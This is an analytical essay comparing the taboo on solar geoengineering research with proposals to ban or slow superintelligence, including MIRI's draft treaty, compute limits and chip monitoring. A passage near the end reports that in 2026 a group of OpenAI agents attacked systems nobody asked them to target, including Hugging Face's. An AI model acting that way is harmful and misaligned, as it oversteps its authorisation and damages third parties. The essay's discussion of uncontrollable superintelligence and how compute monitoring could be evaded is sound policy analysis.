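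Heninger's main lesson for AI is that "preventing research can prevent implementation". He also sees similarities between geoengineering and AI, including possible global benefits that far exceed the direct costs, the ability of a single actor to affect the whole world, and unclear or missing rules. Building human-level AI would probably cost enough to exclude most actors, but not so much that only the largest countries could afford it. Economic growth and technical progress could let more actors afford it, though he notes that the two technologies differ here because computer prices fall faster than aircraft prices.

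The lesson about research is harder to apply to AI. Korzekwa thinks social norms are the most useful thing the three cases share, and that scientists have particular influence early on, when a field is small and a few prestigious people set its limits. Their influence also crosses borders more easily than national rules do. But the norm against geoengineering worked by making a topic taboo within one research community, and he isn't sure this can work for AI, which already has a large body of research and many people who have built careers on it.

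Geoengineering also has a long gap between an experiment and a cooler planet, because someone would have to build aircraft and pay for decades of injections. The gap is short in AI, because a company that has trained a powerful model already has what people were worried about. Korzekwa suspects that developers could make progress towards dangerous systems while deploying little along the way.

Maas, who is more hopeful about restraint than most, reaches a similar view from his weapons cases. He names several features that seem to have helped governments or companies give up a technology on their own:

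- a long path of development with an uncertain payoff;
- no profitable uses along the way;
- a single institution in control of the technology;
- public aversion.

Korzekwa finds the conditions on his list absent or weaker in AI, and adds that AI lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible. Solar geoengineering fits his list much better. Its payoff is distant and uncertain, and apart from a few "cooling credits" there has been almost nothing to sell. No single institution controls it, but public suspicion has been strong enough to stop experiments. AI might come close only on public aversion, since Korzekwa thought people were ready to support concrete limits on it.

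The restraint that Heninger described has also weakened. When he said in March 2023 that nobody was doing outdoor aerosol experiments, Make Sunsets had already carried out small releases in Mexico. By 2025 the company had launched more than 120 balloons of sulfur dioxide, according to the newsletter *Solar Geoengineering in 2025*, and the US Environmental Protection Agency was asking it for information. These releases are far too small to cool the planet. But they came from a start-up, which doesn't need climate scientists' approval or a grant from their funding agencies, and neither does Stardust, a much better-funded start-up. Heninger's account explains how opponents restrained universities, whereas companies do most of the work on advanced AI.

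### What one case can prove

Geoengineering is a reasonable candidate for a counterexample to the claim that technology can't be stopped. Journalist Garrison Lovely's essay *Human-level AI is not inevitable*, published in Obsolete, quotes this claim from a manifesto of effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement in favour of faster technological progress: "The ratchet of progress only ever turns in one direction." If this means that people promptly build every valuable technology they can, one counterexample is enough to refute it. Heninger similarly concludes that human-level AI could be feasible and still not be created.

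A more careful believer in inevitability would say "eventually", a claim that no delay could disprove. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates resistance to geoengineering either from 1974, when someone first proposed it, or from 2006, when the taboo broke, so the resistance has lasted about fifty years at most. Korzekwa thinks the shortage of research needs explaining. He isn't surprised that nobody has used geoengineering yet, because it would work within months or years and warming is not yet doing very much damage, so governments that expect to need it later can wait.

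A delay can still be worth having. Grace complains that people worried about AI tend to treat any temporary pause as if it lasted no time at all. In *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* (2023), Heninger says that most of the historical evidence concerns global pauses of about fifty years. He considers this evidence useful for thinking about a pause of a century, but much less useful for one of a thousand years.

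Lists of past cases can't show how likely restraint is for AI. Maas argues that we under-count restraint, because abandoned weapon designs are less well known than the weapons governments built, and historians may assume that a dropped project was never feasible. He is probably right, but the lists can also make restraint look more common than it is. AI Impacts set out to collect cases where people resisted a technology, so its collection has no failures to compare them with. Twenty successes would be much more impressive out of forty attempts than out of a thousand. A reader of Heninger's follow-up made the same complaint, and suggested that bans tend to fail when people can make the banned technology cheaply and in secret.

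How much governments gave up also matters. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, the blogger natezsharpe collects precedents in favour of restraint but acknowledges their limits. Biological weapons and atmospheric nuclear tests offered no direct economic reward, and countries had other weapons or could test underground. By contrast, he writes, the world was putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI in 2025. Many of the agreements also date from 1963 to 1975, which may have been an unusually good time for cooperation.

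Heninger's partial answer is that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several points in the AI supply chain, so regulators would have few actors to deal with. He also argues that innovation depends on clusters of skilled people and capital, which usually don't move abroad when regulation crushes them. American rules on nuclear power, for example, seem to have slowed reactor research around the world.

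One commenter replied that nuclear power takes much longer to pay off than AI. A company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later, so politicians would find it harder to support strict rules. The response was that few policymakers expected AI to raise economic growth to 20 per cent or more within a decade. They might expect one extra percentage point, which is similar to the incentive for some technologies that countries have rejected. On that view, the political opportunity for restraint depends on officials underestimating AI, and it will shrink as they see what the systems can do.

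## Would the five commitments work if they were written for AI?

Most of the five commitments would restrain AI less than they would restrain solar geoengineering. The main exception is the ban on outdoor experiments, which could become a ban on large training runs, the computations that produce AI models. Even this ban would need different rules, because officials couldn't judge a training run by its stated purpose.

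The translation below is this report's own, and it applies the five commitments to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a useful comparison because it contains a draft treaty written specifically for AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

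### The translation

| 2022 commitment | AI version | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| No public funding | No public money for developing superintelligence | Companies pay for most of the work |
| No outdoor experiments | No training runs above a certain size | Better methods make small runs more powerful |
| No patents | No patents on methods of building it | Developers can rely on secrecy and computing power |
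| No deployment if others develop it | No use of superintelligent systems from elsewhere | The danger may start before anyone buys the system |
| Objection in international institutions | Objection to superintelligence as an accepted goal | The US president treats it as a prize |

A ban on public funding would matter little to AI companies, because they can raise money from investors. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, was preparing to sell shares to the public and put its potential market at $30 trillion. Although a potential market isn't income, one that large helps explain why investors would replace a lost government grant.

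Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares AI with the ozone-destroying chemicals that governments began phasing out in 1987. The market for those chemicals was about $10 billion, while Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, had a stock market value of $4 trillion. Market size and stock market value aren't directly comparable, and Scher roughly guesses that the AI industry is about thirty times larger. A funding ban could still influence academics. Scher and his co-authors suggest that governments begin by restricting the funding and publication of research, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

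Refusing patents would probably achieve even less. A patent requires its owner to publish the invention, but an AI company can instead keep its methods secret and rely on having more chips than its rivals. Researchers at MIRI point to the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which uses the patent system in the opposite way. It lets government agencies forbid inventors to disclose, or even use, inventions that bear on national security.

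The fourth commitment would have governments refuse superintelligent systems built elsewhere, which offers little protection if such a system is dangerous as soon as it exists. Boycotting companies before they build one might do more good. A boycott would have little effect on solar geoengineering, because almost nobody sells it, but AI companies need customers. A large group of countries could promise to buy nothing from any company pursuing superintelligence, if they were willing to give up some very useful products.

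Under the fifth commitment, governments would object whenever an international body treated superintelligence as a normal goal. They would face opposition from US President Donald Trump. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He also said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake, so diplomats drafting a resolution against superintelligence would have to specify which meaning they intended.

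A ban on large training runs is more promising, because developers need thousands of expensive chips for them. But an exemption for basic research, like the one in the 2022 proposal, would gradually undo a limit on training, because research reduces the computation needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After four years at that rate, a company could stay within the limit and match a model that would need about 80 times the limit today. Progress can also be sudden, as when the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

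### What the MIRI draft would do

MIRI published its draft in November 2025. Article I forbids countries to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to let anyone under their jurisdiction work towards it. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account from May 2026, MIRI modelled this on Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries with nuclear weapons promise not to help others get them. The MIRI draft goes further by also requiring members to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop countries that haven't joined.

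The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, and developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft therefore limits computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
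| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions such as medical AI |
| Further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Keeping more computing power together than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide | Only in declared facilities that inspectors monitor |

These limits are strict. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than ten times that amount. Under them, people could keep using existing models, but companies couldn't use more computation to train better general ones.

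The limit on unmonitored chips supports the limit on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Running efficiently, sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore experiment, but a prohibited run would be impractical.

Governments would have 120 days to register larger clusters and bring them into monitored facilities. They would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes a machine needed to produce them. Existing chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 chips but might find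 it quite difficult to locate clusters of fewer than 100. Their rule covers some clusters that governments may not be able to detect.

The draft also restricts research that could make the training limits useless. The restrictions cover research on more efficient ways to train general models, ways to spread training across separate sites, and better AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and rely on whistleblowers. Scher called checking compliance with the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

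Unlike the geoengineering proposal, the MIRI plan depends on the United States and China. They would form its first Executive Council, and each could veto any decision. Developing countries, which hold most of the votes in Gupta and colleagues' plan, would have no vote on this council unless the two powers admitted them. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that the two countries do most of the advanced AI work and no agreement could succeed without them.

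The plan would offer other countries access to AI chips if they joined, and threaten sanctions if they pursued superintelligence. If those measures failed, members could sabotage or bomb the facilities involved. A country could leave with a year's notice, but would have to give up its large chip clusters first. The 2022 proposal has no comparable incentives, enforcement measures or withdrawal terms.

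### A test flight and a training run

An example shows why the two designs differ so much. Suppose a university team wants to release a small amount of reflective particles in the stratosphere and measure how they spread, much as Harvard planned with SCoPEx. The team applies for a permit and explains the flight's purpose. Under the 2022 proposal, an official sees that the team wants to develop solar geoengineering and refuses the permit.

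Suppose a company wants to use 10²⁵ FLOP to train a general AI model that it plans to sell as a programming assistant, a tutor and a research tool. If an official asks about the purpose of the training, the company can truthfully describe those products, even though the same training might also bring the company closer to superintelligence.

Judging dual-use AI work by its stated aims can fail even if everyone is honest. Scher says that AI systems become more dangerous as they become more powerful, whereas people can distinguish nuclear power from nuclear weapons fairly clearly.

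Under the MIRI draft, the official wouldn't need to know the company's purpose. The training run would be illegal because it is ten times over the limit, and unauthorized development beyond the draft's limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. If the company reduced the run to 10²³ FLOP, it would have to show inspectors its code and data, use only approved methods, and wait for both the American and the Chinese inspectors to agree.

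The geoengineering proposal could also set a size limit. Governments could ban anyone from releasing more than a certain mass of reflective material into the stratosphere and check what aircraft carried. A research flight through a volcanic plume, the case Gernot Wagner raised in 2022, releases no such material, so it could go ahead without an argument about its purpose.

An AI agreement would still require someone to check what the chips are being used for. Korzekwa pointed out that people can recognize a nuclear power plant early in its construction, but may find it difficult to tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine. MIRI proposes putting inspectors inside data centres, where they could measure power use and rerun samples of the work the operator had declared. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips, because training requires chips to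 exchange far more data than running a finished model does. Scher described the research on these methods as early-stage, and was unsure whether limits on connections would still work if developers got better at training across scattered chips.

The draft also assumes that people can safely keep running existing models. MIRI thought this was reasonable in 2025, when models didn't clearly seem able to speed up AI research much. It warned that if models could automate a substantial part of that research, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. Models may already have reached that point. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to help build its successors. If he is right, a treaty signed now would need more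 intrusive inspections than MIRI planned.

### Does everyone have to join?

Biermann and colleagues think a willing coalition could weaken solar geoengineering by denying it legitimacy, even if the United States stayed out. Scher and colleagues reject that standard for superintelligence, writing that nobody can be allowed to build it "even once".

They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. A coalition that included neither country would leave out most of the work it wanted to stop.

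The nuclear treaty shows how demanding MIRI's standard is. People generally credit the treaty with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired them. Korzekwa makes a similar point about nuclear power. Someone worried about nuclear waste probably thinks two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so preventing most plants removes most of the risk. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, preventing most such systems wouldn't be enough.

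A country that tried solar geoengineering alone would have to keep injecting aerosols for years, so other governments would have time to make it stop. With a superintelligence, they might have no time to act. Someone who expects AI's dangers to grow gradually can therefore accept an incomplete coalition, unlike someone who thinks the first superintelligence could kill everyone.

But a good reply to MIRI is that a norm against superintelligence could help governments reach a binding treaty, even if it doesn't stop everyone. In October 2025, researchers and public figures issued a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it. Scher and colleagues present their draft as one way to carry out such a prohibition, although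 they began writing it before the statement appeared.

Some politicians have since taken up the idea:

- **Britain.** Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support it and to build "a coalition of the willing", as Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports. The government declined to back the bill. In October the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake planned to use a Commons debate to call for limits on superintelligence and an international agreement, according to Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*.
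- **The United States.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban in September 2026, along with a pause on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The department would also work with the State Department towards international agreements. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026).

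Some legislators support these proposals, but neither government has adopted them. The proposals still give campaigners politicians who will argue for a ban in public, which a treaty drafted by researchers can't provide.

A serious accident could also make the norm spread faster. Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima disaster, and thinks such events may shape public opinion for decades. Solar geoengineering has had no comparable disaster. In 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei says the attack did little economic damage but helped convince him that developers must slow down.

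MIRI also expects that a social norm against dangerous AI research would have a real effect. Its path to a treaty begins with modest joint promises, such as not using AI to attack critical infrastructure. The United States and China would then share information about their most powerful systems before negotiating limits on training.

The harder problem may be that an AI campaign as slow as the one against geoengineering could finish too late. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published an update whose title put the "intelligence explosion", a period when AI improves itself very quickly, in 2027.

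### The case against a ban

The most obvious drawback of not building advanced AI is losing what it could do for people. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable only a few years later. He runs a company that profits from AI, but that doesn't mean he is wrong about the benefits. If he is even partly right, a long ban could lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented.

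Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up useful technology and America's lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets. They also admit that governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers and computers, though they think superintelligence would concentrate power even more. Their exceptions for medicine and other specific uses would preserve some of the benefits. Nobody knows how many of the benefits Amodei hopes for would require more powerful general systems.

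Another objection is that countries that stayed out of the agreement would gain an advantage. Amodei thinks not building AI could leave it to authoritarian governments. Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. This objection is much stronger against one country's ban than against a treaty that includes China and has inspections.

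Scher replies that superintelligence isn't an advantage if nobody can control it, because it would kill its owners too. That argument works if governments believe it. But AI short of superintelligence can still give a country better weapons and a stronger economy, so leaders may want to get as close to superintelligence as possible. MIRI sets its limit far below superintelligence because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins.

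Some people who take these dangers seriously therefore prefer to slow AI down. Amodei's plan would let companies keep training models, but give them more time to make each one safe. He proposes putting independent evaluators inside companies, then coordinating among democracies, and finally seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers couldn't learn much about the real dangers from such weak models. He argues that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

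Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, but Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and points out that Amodei's company is winning that competition. A voluntary slowdown would depend on companies that stand to lose a great deal from it.

The AI Futures Project proposes something stricter in *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Axios' *First look*, the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" that delayed superintelligence until 2040. Companies would make everything public except the numerical settings of their finished models, so outsiders could check their work. Rodriguez and Cox explain that the economy would still grow extremely fast, so people would keep most of AI's benefits while they waited. Semafor reports that supporters of faster progress have criticized the plan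 because they reject the claim that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

The slowdown plan and MIRI's differ partly on how much time people need. MIRI wants to stop training of the most powerful AI, perhaps for decades but not permanently, until researchers have a long record of solving safety problems. The slowdown plan lets carefully supervised development continue. That reduces what people give up by waiting, but a verified slowdown still requires the United States and China to trust each other's inspections, and a country that cheated would start with more capable AI than it would have under a ban.
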